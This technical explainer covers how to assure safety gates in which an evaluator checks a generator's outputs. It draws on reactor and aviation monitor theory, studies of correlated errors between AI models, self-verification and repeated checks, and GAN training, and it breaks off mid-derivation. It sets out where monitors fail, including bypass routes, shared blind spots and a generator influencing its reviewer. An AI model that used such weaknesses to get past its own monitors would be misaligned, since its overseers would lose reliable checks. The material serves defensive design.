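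p(both fail) = p(A fails) × p(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly demands that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Assessors usually don't know it and can't easily estimate it.

### The chance that the backup has a flaw

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by replacing the backup's failure rate with the probability that it can fail at all. Call the complex system A and the simple backup B. B is *perfect* if it would never have a critical safety failure, however long it operated. It could depart from some detail of its requirements and still be perfect. Because B is simple enough to analyse thoroughly, engineers can reasonably defend the claim that it is perfect, though they might be wrong.

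| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | Safe | Safe |
| **A fails** | Safe | Possible failure |

The protection can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives an upper bound:

p(system fails) ≤ p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid here because any imperfection in B is a fixed property of its design. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail on that demand, but it can't make B more likely to contain a flaw.

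*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this kind of independence with two urns. One urn holds a ball for each demand the plant could face, colored black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for each program that comparable teams could have written for B, colored black if the program is flawed. Drawing from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other. With two ordinary failure rates there would be only one urn, because the same demand determines whether each system fails.

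If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, testing alone would require about 300,000 demands without a failure to support that figure.

The theorem takes both probabilities as known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them. They can estimate A's failure rate by testing. The probability that B is imperfect is a degree of belief, based on evidence such as a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and a clean test record. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1% and 0.01% are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience in assigning them. Testing alone is weak evidence of perfection. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests would not increase confidence that B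 is perfect, because a tiny failure rate would explain the same record.

An assessor's two estimates may also depend on each other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, and so have less confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one term, C, the probability of a fault that defeats both systems:

p(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

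British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. With that value for C, the bound in the example doubles to about one in 50,000, which is still 50 times better than A alone. Improving B further makes little difference. Rushby's version uses a 0.1% chance that B is imperfect instead of 1%, and the bound only falls from one in 50,000 to about one in 91,000. Zhao and colleagues cite a claimed failure probability of one in a billion for the combined safety systems of the UK European Pressurised Reactor. With C at one in 100,000, this form of the argument could not support that claim.

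Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a method that doesn't need C, which they summarize as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The remaining doubt of up to 15% matters because the argument puts no useful limit on the failure rate if either claim is false.

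### False alarms and monitored aircraft

Since either system at Sizewell B can shut down the reactor, a backup reduces missed shutdowns but adds unnecessary ones. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from false activations separately. The rarity of demands doesn't reduce this risk, because a false activation can happen whenever there is no demand. The 9,990 harmless outputs in the earlier example create the same problem for an AI gate. If B might also never activate falsely, its rate of false activations is at most the rate expected from an imperfect B multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

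An aircraft can't simply shut down in flight. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the analysis to *monitored architectures*, in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if the channel violates a safety property. The rest of the aircraft then ignores that channel, and another system takes over. This is closer to a generator and an evaluator than the arrangement at Sizewell B, where both systems watch the same reactor. The bound is similar:

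rate of undetected failures ≤ M + channel's failure rate × p(monitor is imperfect)

M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. If the channel violates a safety property once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected failure in a billion hours. Aircraft guidelines already allow a system that needs Level A assurance, the highest level, to combine a Level C working channel with a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby offer their result as a formal basis for such rules.

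A one-in-a-thousand chance that the monitor has a flaw that causes misses is low enough to substantially reduce the risk of undetected failures. All the false alarms in this design come from the monitor, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of a flaw that causes them might have to be as low as one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

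The harm from a false alarm varies widely. A false fuel warning sends the pilots to a troubleshooting procedure, but a false alarm on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997 endangered the aircraft. The Airbus A300 was stalling repeatedly and rolling violently. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The roll rate was real, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

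### When the evaluator is a learned model

A trained classifier or reviewer model has no comparable claim to perfection. Its behaviour depends on very many learned parameters, and nobody can formally specify all of the harm it should catch. A single miss in testing proves it imperfect. For a safety system, Littlewood and Rushby would then require engineers to replace the whole channel. Developers of learned evaluators instead expect some misses and report them as a rate.

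A learned evaluator is therefore imperfect with probability 1, or very close to it. In the earlier example, where the generator proposes something harmful once in 1,000 outputs, the bound becomes 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. That is the same as the risk with no gate, so the theorem provides no evidence that the evaluator makes the system safer.

The gate may still be very useful. The theorem assumes that an imperfect evaluator fails whenever it matters, but the one in the opening example catches nine out of ten harmful outputs. The evidence for that benefit is a measured miss rate, which, unlike a proof of perfection, doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to test.

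Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement in a way that might seem to help. They call B *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is below some very small number ε. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, a failure rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance of no failure in the plant's lifetime. The bound becomes:

p(system fails) ≤ ε × p(B is quasi-perfect) + p(A fails) × p(B is not quasi-perfect)

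The ε term is not multiplied by A's failure rate, because B's rare failures might occur on exactly the demands where A fails. If ε is 0.0001, B has a 1% chance of not being quasi-perfect, and A fails on one demand in 1,000, the bound is about one failure in 9,000 demands. Testing can directly support a claim of quasi-perfection, unlike a claim of perfection, but showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 representative trials without a failure. In a sample of only 52 real cases, Claude Code's two-stage classifier missed about nine.

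Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the idea of possible perfection to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers can assure a guard built without AI, but not one that relies on machine learning. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to focus on using AI safely within a larger system rather than on making the AI itself safe. This advice is easier to follow at a reactor, where temperature, pressure and flow indicate danger, than with a chatbot, where the harm may lie in the meaning of a paragraph.

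*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes monitors for conventional software, which can often check behaviour against a clear safety specification, from monitors for neural networks, which may have no such specification. A monitor that flagged every input would make the network safe but useless. The paper therefore proposes monitors that offer a statistical guarantee.

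### Simple monitors in aviation

Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by keeping machine learning out of both the monitor and the backup controller. The Simplex architecture allows this even when the main controller is learned. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design to complement pre-deployment testing and verification, because realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified.

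The backup has to be a different kind of system, since a second copy of the same software would contain the same faults. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in mission-critical engineering, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern was faults shared by all identical copies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives a similar reason for combining different algorithms or sensors in systems with learned components.

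Aviation has a standard for this approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative when engineers can't certify a complex function by examining its design. Its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the draft second edition of that standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a mistake by the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, these parts have to meet the standard for software that could destroy the aircraft. The approach saves work because these parts are much simpler than the autopilot.

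The designer also has to consider every condition in which the complex function might operate, such as each range of speeds. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

This guarantee reduces performance. As Jäger and colleagues explain, the freedom a Simplex system can give its main controller depends on how much of the safe region engineers have certified. If the fallback could recover from 100 states but the proof covers only 60, the monitor also has to intervene in the other 40. Engineers accept these false alarms in exchange for a guarantee against misses. They also have to design a new switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes.

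A system with a run-time monitor still needs other checks. According to *GURU*, recent guidance from European and American aviation regulators and an industry standard still in development place learned components within a development process that includes independent verification. *GURU* extends the Simplex pattern to several levels of AI agents, where a rules engine chooses between the agents' proposals and the results of validated algorithms.

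Some gates for AI agents follow a verified procedure but make fallible judgments. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate can prevent changes from taking effect without approval, but whether the approval is correct "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent", unlike a runtime shield's check of a formal constraint.

### What any gate needs

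The parts around a learned evaluator can still be ordinary software that engineers can inspect and verify. Checking them is worthwhile because the residual-risk formula assumes they work.

Every output has to pass through the gate. If 5% of harmful outputs reach the user's system by an unchecked route and the evaluator misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%, and even a perfect evaluator would only reduce it to 5%. Some OpenAI users created such a route by writing rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

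The evaluator's verdict also has to take effect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

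The generator must not be able to alter the evaluator, its settings or the data it relies on. Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers should protect the monitor from corruption by data from unassured sources, and the draft standard includes a component that checks such data before the monitor uses it. For a coding agent, the simplest equivalent is to store the gate's code and rules where the agent lacks write permission. It is harder to stop the agent from influencing a reviewer model through the output itself, because the reviewer has to read the output to judge it.

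The evaluator also has to check for the right property. The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a perfect monitor is "only as good as the properties that it monitors". Their definition of perfection leaves out the choice of property, because a rule such as the limit on roll rate may identify a fault well in ordinary flight and badly in a stall. They recommend taking properties from the *safety case*, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, and not from each component's requirements, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves. On the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

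Finally, the system needs something safe to do after a rejection. A reactor can shut down and a chatbot can refuse to answer, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Blocking a coding agent's attempt to delete a database usually leaves the user no worse off. But if the agent is moving the database and has already deleted the old copy, blocking the command that writes the new one could cause the data loss the gate is meant to prevent. For a task like that, the evaluator has to judge the whole plan before the first irreversible step.

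## Errors that generator and evaluator share

An evaluator can have a low miss rate in testing and still let through many of its generator's errors. This happens when the two have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that the generator makes and the evaluator fails to catch, often for the same reason. Building the evaluator separately doesn't rule this out, because some cases are hard for generators and evaluators alike.

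Suppose a tenth of a generator's tasks are hard. The generator makes an error on 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. A separately built evaluator is weak on the same tasks. It would miss 55% of errors on the hard tasks and 5% on the others, which is also 10% when averaged over all tasks. Multiplying the two averages suggests that an error gets through on 1% of tasks. The true figure is 3.25%, because more than half of the errors occur on the hard tasks, where the evaluator is weakest. The evaluator therefore misses 32.5% of the generator's errors.

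The extra 2.25 percentage points are the covariance, which is also why engineers couldn't multiply the failure rates of the two reactor shutdown systems. The "possibly perfect" argument can't be used to avoid it when the evaluator is learned. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects the covariance to grow when the same model, or related ones, both write software and test it. A model that tends to write a flawed pattern probably treats that pattern as normal, and so is less likely to flag it.

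### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The method's benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

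*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests and then ran on a million more. A heavily tested reference program supplied the correct answers.

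Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If 27 programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, exactly eight would fail together on about two inputs in a billion billion. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

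*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Each of 23 models, run across five coding-agent systems, wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 115 such cases.

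Most of the failing programs shared a mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

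Changing the programming language or the agent didn't prevent the overlap. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members were wrong. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387. The other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The median was zero with or without voting, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Voting can't remove errors that two members share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

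Both experiments tested redundant programs, not evaluators. A redundant program has to solve the whole problem, while an evaluator sees a proposed answer and may have an easier way to check it, so its errors could overlap less with the generator's. But an evaluator that solves the problem again, as those Zhou and colleagues studied often did, is in effect a second version of the program.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

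Multiple-choice questions are a simple way to test whether language models share errors. If two models both get a four-option question wrong and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards. On one of them, HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, according to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%.

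Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. A developer who replaces a weak evaluator with a stronger one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some of the evaluator's independence from the generator.

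The comparison with one third probably overstates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. People who had never met would also agree on a trick answer. Faulty answer keys could add to the correlation among the best models, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Plausible wrong answers are still a problem for a safety gate, because the evaluator is prone to the same mistakes as the generator.

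In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models and corrected for chance, because two models that are nearly always right will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Ghanem summarizes the result as errors becoming more correlated as capability rises. This adds to the problem Zhou and colleagues found, that evaluators missed more of the errors made by stronger generators.

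Polling several models can therefore give less protection than the number of models suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is consistent with the result for the anti-missile programs, where voting also beat the average program but not the best ones, which never failed. Voting still protects a developer who doesn't know which model is best.

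Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much shared errors reduce the benefit of combining several programs. They tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. The figure was below 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model, and higher but still under half when they came from different models.

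### A model's own errors

These studies compare models that do the same task, whereas *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the overlap between generator and evaluator directly. Each of six open models that accept images and text answered five sets of questions about medical images, then judged its own answers in a fresh session without an answer key. The miss rate averaged 71% across models and datasets.

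To check whether the high miss rate simply meant that the models accept almost anything, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge every one, without telling them which model had produced it. They adjusted for how lenient each model was and how easy its errors were to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

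One possible explanation is *self-preference*, the tendency of a model to favour its own output whether it is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Models favoured their own correct answers, but on average their preference for their own wrong answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Two of the six models showed the opposite pattern. The evidence that models accept their own errors more readily is therefore stronger than the evidence that self-preference doesn't fully explain it.

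The distinction affects the remedy. If a model responds to its own style, rewording the answer before the check might help, but rewording won't help if the model misreads an image the same way each time. To test the second possibility, the researchers hid the wrong answers and had the same model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% became correct.

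Using such an evaluator for feedback lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds of judging and revising. Many wrong answers remained because the evaluator kept approving them.

The exact rates shouldn't be applied to other systems, because the models were mostly small (4 to 8 billion parameters) and the images were difficult. Across five models, the miss rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. Models' preference for their own errors is more informative, because it appeared in all six models and the test for it held the questions and wrong answers fixed.

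### Why repeated checks help less each time

A developer might respond to a high miss rate by running the evaluator several times and accepting an output only if every check passes. This works well if each check has an independent chance of catching the error, but much less well if the evaluator misses some errors every time.

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 wrong answers, always missing 20 of them and missing each of the other 80 with a probability of 12.5%. The first check lets through all 20 undetectable errors and about ten of the others, for a miss rate of 30%. A second check leaves about 21 errors, rather than the nine that would remain if the second check also missed 30%, because two thirds of the errors that passed the first check were undetectable.

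Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general model. Each wrong answer has its own miss probability, α, which is high for errors that suit the evaluator's blind spots and low for obvious ones. An answer with miss probability α survives k checks with probability αᵏ. Let m be the average of αᵏ over all the generator's wrong answers, and let p be the share of answers that were correct before checking. If the evaluator never rejects a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

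p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

Han's main example starts with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and an evaluator that misses 30% of errors on average. If every error had the same miss rate α, five checks would leave 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the wrong answers, and 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct. Han instead lets α vary between errors, so that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five checks then leave about 4.9% of the wrong answers, and 95.3% of the accepted answers are correct.

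| Number of checks | Correct, if checks are independent | Correct, with correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two calculations agree after one check, so a developer who measured only the first check would not know that they later diverge. After five checks, the calculation that assumes independence underestimates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 20, because each check removes errors the evaluator can catch and leaves those more likely to fool it. In this example, the first check misses 30% of the errors it receives, the second 51%, the third 62%, the fourth 69% and the fifth 74%.

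Reliability keeps rising in the table because every error has some chance of being caught. If the evaluator always misses some errors, extra checks can't raise reliability past a certain limit. Suppose a generator produces 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the evaluator can never catch ten of the wrong ones. Even after unlimited checks, 100 right and ten wrong answers remain, so only 100/110, or about 91%, of the accepted answers are correct. Similarly, if one in 1,000 outputs is harmful and the evaluator always misses 10% of those, extra checks can't reduce the risk below one in 10,000.

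Extra checks can make results worse when the evaluator rejects correct answers, and it may reject some unusual ones repeatedly. In another of Han's examples, a single check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct answers are almost certain to pass every time. The share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after 20, because by then the checks have removed most of the correct answers, while the errors that are hardest to detect still pass.

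Han's model treats repeated verdicts on the same answer as independent once α is known. That assumption suits repeated runs of one evaluator better than a mixed group. Han also tested the method only on synthetic data, generating 4,000 cases from a known distribution and showing that the method could recover it. This checks the mathematics and the estimates but doesn't show that real evaluators have a correlation of 0.3 or a 10% blind spot. For evidence from real models, Han cites Guneet Kohli's 2026 study, in which nine leading model judges from seven families together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

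### Kinds of independence

If repeated checks by one evaluator add little, the alternative is to use an evaluator that differs from the generator in a way that matters. An evaluator can be independent of the generator in one sense but not in others.

| Kind | What is separate | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation in which each works | The model and its habits |
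| Information | The evidence each has | The same misreading of that evidence |
| Model | The trained network | Much of the training data |
| Method | The way of reaching a verdict | A mistake in the requirements |
| Organization | Staff, management and budget | The same model, bought from the same supplier |

Organizational independence is the traditional requirement. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, calls for independent checkers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet these conditions while licensing the same model. The separation still protects the checkers from pressure by a manager who wants to ship on time, but it does not ensure that they will notice errors the developer misses.

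The easiest way to separate an evaluator from a generator is to give it a separate context, since a developer only has to start a new session. This keeps the earlier conversation from influencing the evaluator, and withholding the agent's reasoning from its reviewer serves a similar purpose. The evidence that a separate context helps the evaluator find new errors is weak. The models in *Verification Mirage* judged their answers in fresh sessions and still favoured their own mistakes. In Song's experiments, the same model scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false reports avoided when it reviewed in a new session, compared with 27.1% in the original session, but the difference was not statistically significant.

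An evaluator needs evidence that can separate a right answer from a wrong one, and additional context may not contain any. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of a medical image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, the models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Telling them the region's position along the relevant axis raised this to 57%. When they were given a true fact about the other axis instead, the figure was 44%.

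A different method can help even if the model stays the same. In Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck procedure, the model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. A fresh session looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and a final step decides which answer the observation supports. Averaged over the five datasets, the miss rate fell from about 73% to 40%, but the published accuracy figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 16% to 38%. Overall discrimination improved only modestly, from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing scores 50%.

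Tests, program analysers and proofs differ more from a language model than another prompt does. Ghanem argues that they can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. They can't correct a requirement that was wrong or unclear. In the anti-missile experiment, the specification allowed two readings of a rule about angles, and some programs failed because they implemented a different reading from the one in the reference program. A test written from the same specification could contain the same misunderstanding as the code it tests.

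### A different model or a better one

Many developers would start by using a different model as the evaluator. Song tested this in 900 review sessions on 30 Korean documents: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, and each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models from Google. Song compared ten arrangements and ran each three times on every document.

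In the main comparison, one review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This could be because a different model finds different errors or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate the two. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 documents with complete data, the mixed pair found only 4.1 percentage points more of the errors, and the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

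The two reviewers in the mixed pair also missed many of the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If these misses were independent, the two reviewers would have shared about 54 of them, but they shared 65.

The data have serious problems, most of which Song reports openly:

- The 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work have no raw model output. A Claude session had transcribed the results into files. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created those files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining records are unverified.
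- An automated program decided whether a reported fault matched a planted one, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A matching line number alone was enough to earn credit.
- The program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have given Claude too little credit.
- Results varied widely between runs. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used one of the best-performing mixed pairs.

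The study therefore weakly supports the idea that using a different model helps. Nogueira and colleagues provide better evidence for a partial benefit, since mixing models recovered more of the expected gain from voting than using one model did, but their experiment tested programs instead of reviewers. A developer has to measure whether a particular second evaluator helps.

### Measuring the overlap

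The measurement should use errors that the generator itself made. Planted errors are easier to obtain, but they can mislead because, as *Verification Mirage* shows, an evaluator may catch errors from other sources much more often than those of its own model. The developer can run the generator on tasks with known answers and count how many of its wrong outputs the evaluator accepts.

Ghanem proposes dividing this miss rate by the miss rate on errors from other sources to get the *coincident-failure ratio*. In the example at the start of this section, the evaluator missed 32.5% of the generator's errors but would miss 10% of errors spread evenly across all tasks, so the ratio is 3.25. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means that the evaluator is weaker on this generator's errors, but not necessarily because the two share a weakness. The errors might be difficult for any evaluator.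 Having several evaluators judge errors from several generators, as Jin and colleagues did, can separate general difficulty from a weakness that one pair shares.

If the evaluator's verdicts can vary between runs, the developer can test whether repeated checks will help by running it twice on each wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 300 of 1,000 wrong answers on each run. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. If it accepts 153 both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3, the value in Han's main example.

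Two runs per error are enough to estimate the correlation but not the size of a permanent blind spot. In one of Han's simulations, the evaluator always accepted 10% of the errors. In another, it accepted those same errors 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%, but the results looked nearly the same after five runs per error and became clearly different only after 50.

The value of a second evaluator depends on how many errors both evaluators miss. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 of the same 100 errors. If their misses are independent, Nogueira and colleagues' formula gives an expected overlap of 20 × 20 / 100, or four errors. If they share 16, adding the second evaluator reduces the number of missed errors only from 20 to 16. A less accurate evaluator that missed 30 errors but shared only five with the first would be a better addition, as long as it didn't raise too many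 false alarms.

All of these measurements depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. If another language model supplies the labels, it may have the same blind spot as the generator and the evaluator. It would then mark some shared errors as correct, and the overlap would appear smaller than it is. Jin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their labelling model the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its labels on 98 of 100 sampled cases. An agent's actions often have no reference answer, so people may have to investigate what each action did to determine whether the evaluator was right.

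## How a GAN trains its discriminator, and to what end

Developers can train an evaluator to catch errors it used to miss by giving it examples of those errors, and a generator that keeps searching for new errors can supply the examples. A GAN trains its discriminator in roughly this way, but only to improve the generator. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator does no better than chance at telling generated samples from real ones.

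### The training loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with both sides improving until nobody can tell the counterfeits from real money. The generator, G, is a neural network that turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the sample came from the real data. Training repeats four steps:

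1. G turns a batch of random numbers into generated samples.
2. The training program draws an equal number of real samples from the data.
3. D scores both batches, and the program adjusts D's parameters to raise the scores of real samples and lower those of generated ones.
4. G produces a fresh batch, and the program adjusts G's parameters to raise D's scores for it.

The program can update D several times for each update of G, which keeps D close to the best discriminator for the current generator. Goodfellow and colleagues updated D only once per update of G, which requires the least computation.

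G learns from gradients calculated through D, without ever receiving the real data. These gradients show how a small change to each of G's parameters would affect D's score. A GAN therefore shows its generator how to change a rejected output so that it passes, which is the kind of information that the designer of a safety gate tries to withhold.

The two networks compete over a single quantity, V, which D's updates try to raise and G's updates try to lower:

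min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample, z is a batch entry made up of random numbers, E is an average, and the logarithms are natural. V is highest when D assigns 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated sample.

Early in training, D easily recognizes G's poor samples, so minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))) gives G very little to learn from. If a generated sample's score rises from 0.001 to 0.002, log(1 − D) changes by only 0.001, while log D changes by 0.69. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal early on.

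### A biased coin

For any fixed generator, there is a formula for the best possible discriminator. Let p_data(x) be the probability of sample x in the real data, and p_g(x) its probability among the generator's outputs. D's score for x should maximize p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose each sample is a single coin toss, the real coin is fair, and the generator produces heads 90% of the time. In 100 real tosses and 100 generated ones, about 50 real tosses and 90 generated tosses will be heads, so the best score for heads is 50/140, or 0.36. About 50 real tosses and only ten generated tosses will be tails, so the best score for tails is 50/60, or 0.83.

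Tails score higher than heads, so the generator can raise its average score by producing tails more often. As its share of heads falls, the best discriminator's scores for heads and tails move closer together.

| Generator's share of heads | D* on heads | D* on tails | Best accuracy at telling real from generated | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 70% | 0.10 |
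| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

The last column gives the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, or JSD, which measures how far the generator's distribution is from the real one. It is based on the average of the two distributions, which is 70% heads in the top row. The JSD is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from that average, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The JSD is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

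Goodfellow and colleagues show that if D is always the best discriminator for the current generator, the quantity G has to minimize is

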